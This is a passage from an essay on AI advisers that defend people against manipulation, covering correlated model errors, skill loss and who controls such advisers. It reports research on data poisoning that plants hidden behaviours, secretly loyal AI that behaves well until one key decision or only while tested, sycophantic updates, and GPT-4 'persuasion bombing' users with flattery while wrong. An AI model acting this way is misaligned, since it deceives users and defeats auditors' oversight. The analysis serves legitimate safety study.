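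People could manipulate such scores by deleting statements that aged badly or making only safe, boring ones, so Forethought suggests also tracking who deletes things and who makes interesting claims. Unreliable sources would have a motive to attack the tool or launch rivals. On disputed subjects, Forethought's best guess is that the tool should mark the claim as controversial or let users name the sources they trust. Letting users choose would be risky for someone in an echo chamber, because she would name the sources the persuader had taught her to trust, and the tool would then confirm that trust.

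Hidden interests may be easier to detect in an AI than in a person. Forethought describes "flip tests", in which researchers give a model two scenarios that differ only in which company or ideology holds a position. If the model's answers consistently favor its own developer, the test has exposed an undisclosed bias. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, but a human expert would notice the repetition. A flip test would still miss a model that behaves well until a particular decision comes up.

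Goldhaber's *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* recommends attaching information about origin and authorship to documents, with guarantees that range from a staked reputation for honesty to cryptographic proof. A cryptographic signature can show that a message came from a certain biologist and hasn't been altered since, but not that she is right. A source that stakes more of its reputation has more to lose from a single deception, but only if somebody could later prove the deception.

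These tools could help the unknown writer with the factual part of her argument, because Ruth could trace each fact to a source with a good record. They wouldn't help with the new moral idea, which Ruth would have to judge by its content. She could set aside an hour a week to read arguments by people she has never heard of, drawn at random so that a persuader can't choose which ones she sees. The draw would need a limit of one entry per verified person, or the persuader would fill it with its own arguments. When one of these arguments convinces her, she can wait to accept it until she has asked people she already trusts, who hold different views, to look for flaws.

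## What happens when everyone relies on the same defensive AI

Asking people with different views to look for flaws in an argument helps Ruth only if they don't all miss the same flaw. If they all check the argument with the same defensive AI, they may well miss the same one. This would be a correlated failure, in which one weakness in a shared defense misleads many people at once.

### The same average with a different risk

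Suppose a persuader sends a misleading argument to a million people, and each person's defensive AI has a 1 percent chance of letting it through. If the defenses fail independently, the argument misleads about 10,000 people, give or take 200, and the majority is unaffected. If everyone shares one defense, the argument still misleads 10,000 people on average, but it has a 99 percent chance of misleading nobody and a 1 percent chance of misleading everybody.

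Ruth's own risk is the same whether failures are independent or shared. But she is more likely to recover when they are independent, because nearly everyone she knows can still see the mistake and tell her about it, whereas nobody can after a shared failure.

This matters most when a majority can make an irreversible decision, such as sending out probes to remake every ecosystem they find. With independent defenses, the persuader has practically no chance of winning a majority. With a shared defense, it has a 1 percent chance per attempt, so if it tries once a year, it is more likely than not to succeed within 69 years. If voters can reverse the decision, they lose only the time it takes somebody to find the flaw.

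Using several suppliers helps a lot if their products fail independently. With three equally popular advisers, the persuader has to beat two of them to win a majority, and the chance of that is about 0.03 percent. But if 60 percent of people choose the same adviser, the persuader needs to beat only that one, and the risk is back to 1 percent.

A shared adviser is also less dangerous if people don't always follow it. Suppose each person would answer a question correctly 80 percent of the time alone, but follows the adviser with probability *c*. When the adviser is wrong, the share of people who answer correctly is 0.8(1 − *c*), which falls below half once *c* exceeds 37.5 percent. AI can probably get people to follow it more often than that, judging by how often wrong AI advisers persuaded people in Jones and colleagues' experiments. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) shows how this kind of deference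 to an opinion leader relates to standard measures of correlation.

### Condorcet's theorem and the effective number of advisers

The idea that many judges will catch what one misses goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet. His 1785 jury theorem concerns a vote between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently of each other, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent.

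Even a secret ballot doesn't guarantee independence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), because voters who never talk to each other may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. These common causes make them right or wrong together. If a common cause is misleading, as when a lying witness seems honest, most voters may be wrong, and adding more of them then makes a wrong verdict more likely. A persuader can create this situation on purpose, since every adviser reads the same argument.

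A formula from survey statistics measures how much information a group loses in this way. If *n* advisers have errors with an average correlation of *r* (not the recovery rate in the earlier model), their effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With *r* at 0.3, ten advisers count as 2.7 independent ones, and a million count as about 3.3. The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however many advisers there are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the formula doesn't predict how often a majority will be right, and that three or four advisers couldn't simply replace the whole group.

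Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how often a majority would be wrong even with infinitely many advisers. If each is right with probability *p*, the answer is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation of the underlying judgments that produce the yes-or-no answers. This correlation is usually higher than *r*. Li and Hai measured an average of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. If such advisers are each right 80 percent of the time, an infinite number of them voting together would still be wrong about 14 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one adviser alone.

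### How alike AI models are

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers hundreds of models. It measured how often two models chose the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models that had answered 14,042 questions, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so this agreement doesn't prove that the models learned the same mistakes. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers.

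Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for an interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the models had chosen independently. If filters behave similarly, the unknown writer with a new argument about suffering can't assume that at least one of them will let her through.

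Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Their measure takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy, and divides by the largest possible excess:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The adjustment is needed because two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate are both right on 81 percent of questions by chance.

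Their other main result is that when models judged each other's answers, all nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Ruth's adviser might likewise overlook the persuader's mistakes if the two run on similar models.

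Newer studies have measured the effective number directly. Hossain and colleagues asked models which of two responses was better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models how the sentences in each pair were logically related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

| Advisers | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
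| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Six leading models and five open-weight ones | 0.19 | 3.8 of 11 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |

The three models in the second row come from different companies and were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In the example of three suppliers, a correlation of 0.56 between their failures would raise the chance of at least two failing together from 0.03 percent to at least 0.56 percent.

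Even when all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if the models had been independent. Human panels had an effective number of independent members between 4.0 and 5.8. However, this estimate treats the people as interchangeable, and the sentences were often ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them.

Researchers agree less about how similar models' answers are in open-ended writing, which is closer to moral argument. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that models give nearly the same answers to creative prompts. It found that much of the apparent similarity came from answering the same prompt, and that different instructions reliably increased variety. Some similarity remained, and the paper leaves open how serious it is. None of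 these experiments tested whether different advisers fall for the same manipulation.

### How a flaw can reach everyone

Shared training data is probably the main reason models make similar errors. Developers train models on much of the same public text, so a fallacy or moral blind spot common in that text can end up in many models. In Kohli's experiments, rewording the question barely changed how similar the models' errors were, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The experiments don't establish how much of this similarity comes from training data.

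A model trained on another model's answers will also pick up some of its mistakes. Two products from different companies may even be nearly the same model. Kim and colleagues found that one Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

A model trained on another model's output may pick up more than the visible content. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right,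 checking how a developer trained an adviser could matter as much as checking the training data.

A persuader could also plant text in the data that models learn from, which is called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a project involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on data containing malicious documents. Planting a hidden behavior took roughly the same number of documents in each case, even though the largest dataset was 43 times the size of the smallest. So an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be very hard for a large model. The researchers didn't test whether planted text could make an adviser lenient toward a particular moral argument. If it could, text on a public website might end up in several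 companies' training data, and switching companies would not protect Ruth.

An update can spread a flaw much faster, because every customer may receive it within days. A faulty update to a popular adviser could pass its tests, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update did, and then weaken millions of people's defenses in the same week.

A shared defense also gives the persuader more reason to look for flaws. If 10 million people use one adviser and finding a way past it costs $1 million, the persuader pays 10 cents per person. If those people are split evenly among ten advisers with different flaws, each costing $1 million to get past, the persuader pays $1 per person.

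### What diversity costs

If people use different advisers, some will have a worse one than the best available. Suppose the best adviser fails 1 percent of the time and two others fail 3 percent of the time. If everyone uses the best one, a persuader misleads 1 percent of people on average and has a 1 percent chance of misleading a majority. If people divide evenly among the three, and the failures are independent, the persuader misleads 2.3 percent of people on average but has only a 0.15 percent chance of misleading a majority. Dividing people among the advisers therefore makes society much safer from a bad irreversible decision, but it more than doubles the average person's chance of being misled.

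Few people would volunteer to use a worse adviser. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes a similar conflict between individual and collective interests in a model of hiring. Two firms take turns, in random order, choosing from the same candidates. Each can use its own evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there are cases where each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but both would do better on average if neither used it.

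This happens because when both firms use the algorithm, the second must take the next candidate on the same list, with the same errors. A separate evaluator would have given it a fresh opinion. The comparison with defensive AI is loose, because Ruth doesn't use up an argument by reading it. But the hiring example shows that people can each choose the best available tool and still get a worse result together. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there.

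More advisers also give a persuader more points of attack. If each of ten advisers has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, there is a 9.6 percent chance that at least one will. Diversity is therefore harmful when the persuader needs only one victim, as when any of ten officials can order a launch, but useful when the persuader has to win over six of the ten.

People who consult several advisers also have to deal with disagreement, even when the advisers are good. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often at least two advisers will be on each side. With 20 independent advisers that are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, but there are at least two advisers on each side 61 percent of the time. A user who doesn't expect this may conclude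 that the question is wide open, or pick the side they already preferred.

If a system shows her only the majority's answer, she loses useful information about the size of the majority. With 14 advisers that are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 94 percent of the time overall but only 85 percent after an 8–6 vote. Sasahara and colleagues suggest telling users how much disagreement to expect. They haven't tested this on people, and they limit their proposal to questions with a true answer. On a moral question, leaving out the minority view could hide a reasonable position.

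### The case for a single well-tested defense

If everyone relied on the same defensive AI, developers could spend all their effort on it instead of dividing that effort among several. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, ten units of effort fix every flaw in one program with ten flaws, but only half the flaws in each of two such programs. Developers would also have less testing to do, because each additional defensive AI needs its own thousands of test attacks. Sharing one defensive AI would also give poor and inexperienced users the same protection as everyone else.

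The experiments give this view some support. On three sets of language questions, Kohli's best single model scored 71.8, 84.2 and 91.2 percent, while all nine models voting together scored 72.0, 77.7 and 88.7 percent. But identifying the best model requires knowing the right answers, which nobody does for moral questions.

How good a single defense has to be depends mostly on how similar the alternatives are. Suppose each of three advisers fails with probability *q*. The chance that two particular ones fail together is

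q² + r × q(1 − q).

If each adviser's failure rate *q* is 3 percent and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail about 0.26 percent of the time. A single adviser would have to fail about one-eleventh as often as each of them to protect a majority equally well. If the correlation is 0.56, at least two fail at least 1.7 percent of the time, so a single adviser that fails more than half as often as each of them might protect a majority equally well. Choosing three advisers over one more reliable adviser is therefore hard to justify if the three differ only in name.

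Still, testing can't cover attacks the testers didn't think of, and if everyone uses one adviser, nobody has another to compare it with. A single defense makes most sense for ordinary decisions, where people can find and fix a flaw. For irreversible decisions, society has a good reason to accept somewhat worse advisers in order to have several that differ from each other.

### Remedies for correlated failure

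Buying from different suppliers is the easiest remedy, but it may achieve little by itself. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. The correlation between leading models and weaker open-weight ones was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the effective number and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three leading models in the table did better without the open-weight ones, at 93.3 percent. On a set of safety questions, however, the mixed group was more accurate than those three, with 71.3 percent against 68.0. So a society should measure advisers' errors when choosing among them, rather than rely on their coming from different companies.

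Staggered updates limit how many people a new flaw can reach. If a tenth of users receive an update each month and someone finds a flaw in it within the first month, the other nine tenths never get that flaw. But fixes also spread slowly, so after five months half of users still have any weakness the update was meant to fix. Suppliers could release urgent repairs to everyone at once, but those updates would then be the most likely to spread a new flaw. Staggering also doesn't protect users from a flaw that has been in every version.

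Groups without AI advice could serve as a check on everyone else. If 60 percent of people with an AI adviser support remaking wild ecosystems, but only 30 percent of a thousand people without one do, chance can't explain the gap. The gap would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the adviser had misled anyone, since good advice also changes minds. The groups without AI advice would also need protection from the persuader, perhaps by living apart from AI altogether, and they would miss whatever AI could teach them.

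Another remedy is to require different advisers to agree. The table applies Li and Hai's model to five advisers deciding whether to let a message through. Alone, each adviser passes 80 percent of honest messages and 25 percent of manipulative ones. The correlated columns use ρ = 0.6.

| Rule | Manipulative passed, independent | Manipulative passed, correlated | Honest passed, independent | Honest passed, correlated |
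|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser decides | 25% | 25% | 80% | 80% |
| Three of five must agree | 10% | 21% | 94% | 84% |
| All five must agree | 0.1% | 5% | 33% | 55% |

When advisers are correlated, a majority vote loses most of its benefit. Requiring unanimity still stops much more manipulation than a single adviser does, but it also blocks nearly half of the honest messages. That is too many to block when deciding what Ruth may read. Requiring unanimity is more acceptable for irreversible decisions, because delaying a good proposal usually does little harm in a long reflection.

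Li and Hai tested such rules using 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and computer programs. Setting the number of required votes according to how serious each kind of mistake is reduced losses by about 13 percent compared with a simple majority. Taking shared errors into account reduced losses by another 3 percentage points. Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote barely helped, because the model mostly repeated its mistakes.

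A society could apply the same principle to its voters by requiring irreversible decisions to win a majority among the users of each major adviser, so that a flaw in one adviser wouldn't be enough to pass one. But a flaw in one adviser, or its owner's deliberate influence, could then block any such decision, including one to end the reflection.

All of these remedies work better if people know how closely the advisers' failures are correlated. Hossain and colleagues estimate this from a small set of questions with trusted answers, which isn't possible for the moral part of Ruth's question. Researchers could instead run the same thousand manipulation attempts, built around known falsehoods, against every adviser and count how often an attempt that succeeds against one also succeeds against the others. If most of the successful attempts work against the other advisers too, having ten advisers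 protects a society little more than having one.

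## Dependence on a defensive AI and who controls it

A defensive AI that no persuader can fool could still do harm. People listen to it because it protects them, so whoever controls it is better placed to persuade them than any stranger. In her 2021 essay, Barnes described how an ordinary AI assistant might gain this kind of influence. The assistant gives good answers to everyday questions, which the user can check herself. She comes to expect it to know more than her friends, and asks it questions whose answers she can't check. She lets it filter her information, for example by reading its summaries instead of the news. Eventually she can't easily switch to another product.

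An assistant can learn to mislead its user without anyone intending it. In one of Barnes's scenarios, companies improve their assistants mainly through customer feedback. On disputed questions, customers give the best ratings to an assistant that makes a strong case for what they already believe and a weak case for the other side, so the assistant learns to do this.

The weak step is extending trust from questions Ruth can check to questions she can't. If her adviser has been right about train times and fish populations for five years, she has good evidence that it knows facts and reports them honestly, but much less evidence that it can judge whether a larva's death matters. She may therefore trust it more than it deserves. She may also lose the ability to judge arguments without it, and somebody may take control of it once she relies on it.

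### Loss of skill

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for four weeks to see whether a helpful AI would make them better at spotting fake news. In each of three sessions, participants judged four news items, discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged four new items alone.

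The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it by about 21 percentage points. But on new items, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than at the start. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, which people increasingly took for real.

This looks like a loss of skill, but accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot joined in, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. People seem to have partly recovered between sessions, so the larger drop may reflect tiredness or a short-lived habit of waiting for the answer. The study also had no comparison group that judged the news without a chatbot, and participants may have been bored by week 4.

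If the figures are taken at face value, they give a rough idea of when an adviser is worth its cost in skill. Suppose it is available for a share *s* of Ruth's judgments. It adds 21.3 points when she has it and costs her 15.3 when she doesn't, so she gains overall if

21.3s > 15.3(1 − s), or s > 42 percent.

With the smaller decline of 6.8 points, the threshold is 24 percent. An adviser that is nearly always available would therefore help her on average, even if it weakened her own judgment. But she would have to rely on that judgment if the supplier cut her off, or to notice that someone had taken control of the adviser, and those are the situations in which poor judgment would harm her most.

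*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) did use comparison groups. The researchers gave people fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57 percent of those three problems, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone. The researchers had probably excluded more weak participants from the group that worked alone, which exaggerated the gap. They corrected this in a second experiment with 585 people, where the figures were 71 and 77 percent.

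Each session lasted only about 15 minutes, so participants probably did not forget how to add fractions. The people who worked alone had more practice, and those who used the AI may also have become less willing to try. In the first experiment, the AI users skipped 20 percent of the final problems, compared with 11 percent for those who worked alone. In the second experiment, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

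How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had an AI. Rani and colleagues found that people were better at spotting fakes unaided if their chatbot had asked them guiding questions, and worse if it had given the answer at the start. Neither result proves that the style of help made the difference, because more motivated people may ask for hints and give a chatbot more chances to ask questions. Still, the results give developers some reason to build an adviser that asks Ruth what an argument leaves out before telling her.

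Experts can be affected too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who used AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before they started using AI, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

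Losing a skill isn't always a problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out that people who navigate by GPS are no worse off for having forgotten how to steer by the stars. They think a lost skill matters when a person needs it to see the world accurately, sense what she values or act on her values. Ruth probably doesn't need fractions for any of these. Losing the ability to judge moral arguments would matter, though, because a long reflection consists largely of people judging them.

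### Misplaced trust

People can trust an adviser before they know whether it deserves it. Wachowiak and colleagues report that participants in the warden experiment rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 after four short conversations. They gave this rating before the debriefing, so nobody had told them which assistants had been manipulative or which warnings had been mistaken. Their trust had some basis, because the warden did help them, but a captured warden with the same manner might have earned a similar rating.

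Ruth could try to test her adviser by questioning it. This worked badly in a study that Walsh describes in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. Researchers including Kate Kellogg and Steven Randazzo recorded 72 employees of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The employees sent 4,339 prompts, and in many of them they asked GPT-4 to explain or justify its suggestions.

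When the consultants asked questions, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support its original recommendation. When they pressed further, it apologized, praised them and promised to be transparent, but kept the recommendation. If they still weren't satisfied, it combined claims about its own credibility, more arguments and friendly talk of what "we" could achieve. The researchers call this escalation "persuasion bombing", and it happened even when GPT-4's answer was wrong.

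This seems to conflict with the experiments by Tan and colleagues, in which models gave up many of their right answers as soon as someone objected. But Tan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, while the consultants were discussing a long business analysis. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may respond differently. Persistence is sometimes appropriate, because an adviser that is right should keep its view when Ruth objects. Still, both results suggest that she can learn little about whether an AI is right by challenging it.

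The researchers recommend checking an AI's claims outside the conversation and using separate AI "judge agents" to criticize its output. They also suggest asking for neutral, academic answers, which could make GPT-4's enthusiasm less distracting but would not correct its errors.

### Handing over judgment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied how often people give up their own judgment in ordinary chatbot use. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot. One Claude model screened out conversations of little relevance, such as technical work, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. To protect privacy, the researchers read machine-written summaries of common patterns instead of the conversations.

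The scales measure whether a conversation could lead a person to believe something false, replace her value judgments with the AI's, or act against her values. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to Ruth's case, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead her about which species live there, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

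| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A case is severe for value judgments when the user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI, for instance by telling it that she trusts only its ethical guidance. These cases are rare, but 100 million conversations a day would include about 48,000 of them. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those about society and culture were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three scales, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

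When the users handed over value judgments, they nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they seldom disputed the answer. They were rarely tricked. A defensive AI that only looks for manipulation would have found nothing to flag, because the AI giving the verdict was doing what the user had asked. A defensive AI could also give such verdicts itself.

These figures measure the risk of harm rather than actual harm. In a much smaller share of conversations, the user seemed to have acted on a false belief (0.048 percent) or against her values (0.018 percent). The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgments, but their method could detect one only if the user recognized it and said so in the same conversation. It would have missed anyone whose values an AI had changed without her noticing.

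The rates are also uncertain. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but with only four levels that is a weak test. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". And because the researchers couldn't follow individual users, we don't know whether many people occasionally ask Claude to decide a moral question or a few people do so every day.

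The company would not have spotted the risk from user ratings. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, which they often regretted, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. This supports Barnes's worry about training on customer feedback.

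Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of answers that took over the user's judgment. This was still better than choosing by raw approval.

Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. People may have come to trust AI with more personal questions, or different users may be leaving ratings.

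### Capture

If someone takes control of Ruth's adviser, they gain its advantages over an outside persuader. She has told it which kinds of influence she would resent and how guilty she feels about eating meat, so it has a record of her weaknesses. It could flag honest critics as manipulative, stay silent when a favored persuader misleads her, and summarize the evidence so that one side always sounds slightly weaker. If an adviser with 10 million users changes the minds of only one in 50, it has persuaded 200,000 people, and the other users may have noticed nothing.

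The supplier is in the best position to do this because it already controls the product. Barnes imagined that companies facing unwelcome regulation might use their chatbots to make people feel sorry for an AI companion that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down". An adviser could serve its owner more subtly by being a little slower to flag arguments against regulation.

States can pressure AI suppliers. Barnes mentions XiaoBing and BabyQ, two chatbots in China whose operators took them offline and changed them in 2017 after they made negative remarks about the Communist Party. In her more pessimistic scenarios, authoritarian states spend billions on AI propaganda and press companies to use their chatbots to persuade people of the approved ideology. In a milder scenario, chatbots mostly avoid controversial subjects while the state filters the information around them.

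An intruder or a single employee may be able to redirect the adviser just by changing its instructions. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization. Users noticed quickly because the change was clumsy. They would find it much harder to notice that an adviser had become slightly more lenient toward arguments for remaking wild ecosystems.

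The threat could also come from the defensive AI itself, without anyone breaking into it. If Ruth's adviser were misaligned, it would have the same access to her as the politician's AI had to him.

In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the related danger of secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve its users or its institution while covertly working for somebody else. They were mainly concerned with people seizing political power, but a secretly loyal adviser would also be useful for influencing a long reflection. It could behave perfectly until one important decision, and if it helped to build its successors, it could give them the same loyalty. In that case, a change of management at the supplier would not restore Ruth's control.

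### Rules on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the rule without intending these effects. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

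This would probably cover an adviser that tricked Ruth out of her savings. It's much less clear that it would cover one that tilted her moral views, because a court would have to find significant harm. If she ends up supporting intervention in nature, the court can't call that harmful without taking a side in the debate.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in different directions on persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the dangerous abilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through other rules, such as restrictions on using its products for political campaigning. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its equivalent policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs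 and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. But both OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which makers of the most capable models are expected to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

None of these rules requires an adviser to act in Ruth's interest. A legal duty of loyalty would, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. It would bar the supplier from accepting payment to let a persuader's messages through, and require it to disclose any conflict of interest. The duty would be fairly effective at deterring companies from buying influence over the adviser, because payments and contracts leave records. It would do little against a state that can change the law or an AI with its own aims.

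The duty would also be hard to define for someone who is still deliberating. A lawyer usually knows what the client wants, but Ruth is trying to work out what she wants. If a loyal adviser simply served her present opinions, it would protect them from every good objection. The law could more easily protect the process of deliberation, for instance by requiring the adviser to apply the same standards to arguments on both sides.

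### Who checks the adviser

If Ruth doubts her adviser, she can ask a second AI to examine it, but then she has to trust the second AI. She could rely on an auditor to certify that AI and on a government agency to license the auditor, but someone could gain control of the auditor or the agency too. Each check depends on another judge, so wherever she stops checking, she still has to take something on trust.

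A society can limit this problem, though not solve it, by having several auditors who check each other and answer to different people, rather than a single chain of auditors. As with advisers, having several helps little if they can all fail together, for instance because one company or government controls them. The separate judge agents that Walsh describes would therefore protect Ruth much less if her adviser's supplier also ran them.

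The regress also stops where people can check the answer themselves. Auditors can test whether an adviser catches planted falsehoods, and Ruth can repeat a few of the tests at home. But an adviser that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test, and a rare bias is easy to miss. If an adviser slants one note in 1,000, an auditor who reads 500 random notes has only a 39 percent chance of reading a slanted one. Reading about 3,000 notes raises the chance to 95 percent, but the auditor still has to recognize the slant. Auditors would find bias more efficiently by testing topics where the supplier has something to gain than by sampling at random.

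Ruth could also download an open-weight adviser and run it on her own computer. Nobody could change it overnight, read her conversations or take it away, and outside researchers could study the same version for years. But any hidden loyalty from training would remain, and researchers might miss it, because having a model's weights doesn't mean that anyone can fully interpret them. A persuader could also download the same model and practice against it. Ruth would have to choose between an adviser that its supplier can change and one that her opponents can practice against, unless she adjusted her own copy enough that the practice didn't carry over.

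Easy switching gives suppliers a reason to keep their advice impartial. If Ruth can leave within an afternoon, a supplier that tilts its advice risks losing her as soon as someone exposes it. But she may stay despite the tilt if leaving means losing five years of notes about her reasoning. The law could require suppliers to let her take the notes with her. However, the notes also describe her weaknesses, so a persuader might set up an attractive new adviser just to get them. She would do better to transfer her past arguments and leave out what she had said about her fears. Switching also protects her only if she notices a reason to leave, and it helps little if the next adviser has the same flaws.

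Periods without the adviser would give Ruth practice at thinking without it and let her compare her conclusions. If she thinks about wild animals alone for a week and reaches a different view from the one she holds when her adviser is present, she has a reason to look into why. These periods would also leave her more exposed to manipulation. At the success rates in the warden experiment, if she had no warden for a quarter of her conversations with manipulative assistants, their overall success rate would rise from about 30 to 39 percent. She could avoid most of this added risk by staying away from persuasive AI during the same week.

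On ordinary days, she can take a few minutes to write down her own view of an argument before she reads the adviser's note. If she keeps these records where the adviser can't edit them, after a year she could see how often she had changed her mind to match the adviser, on which subjects, and whether she could still explain why.
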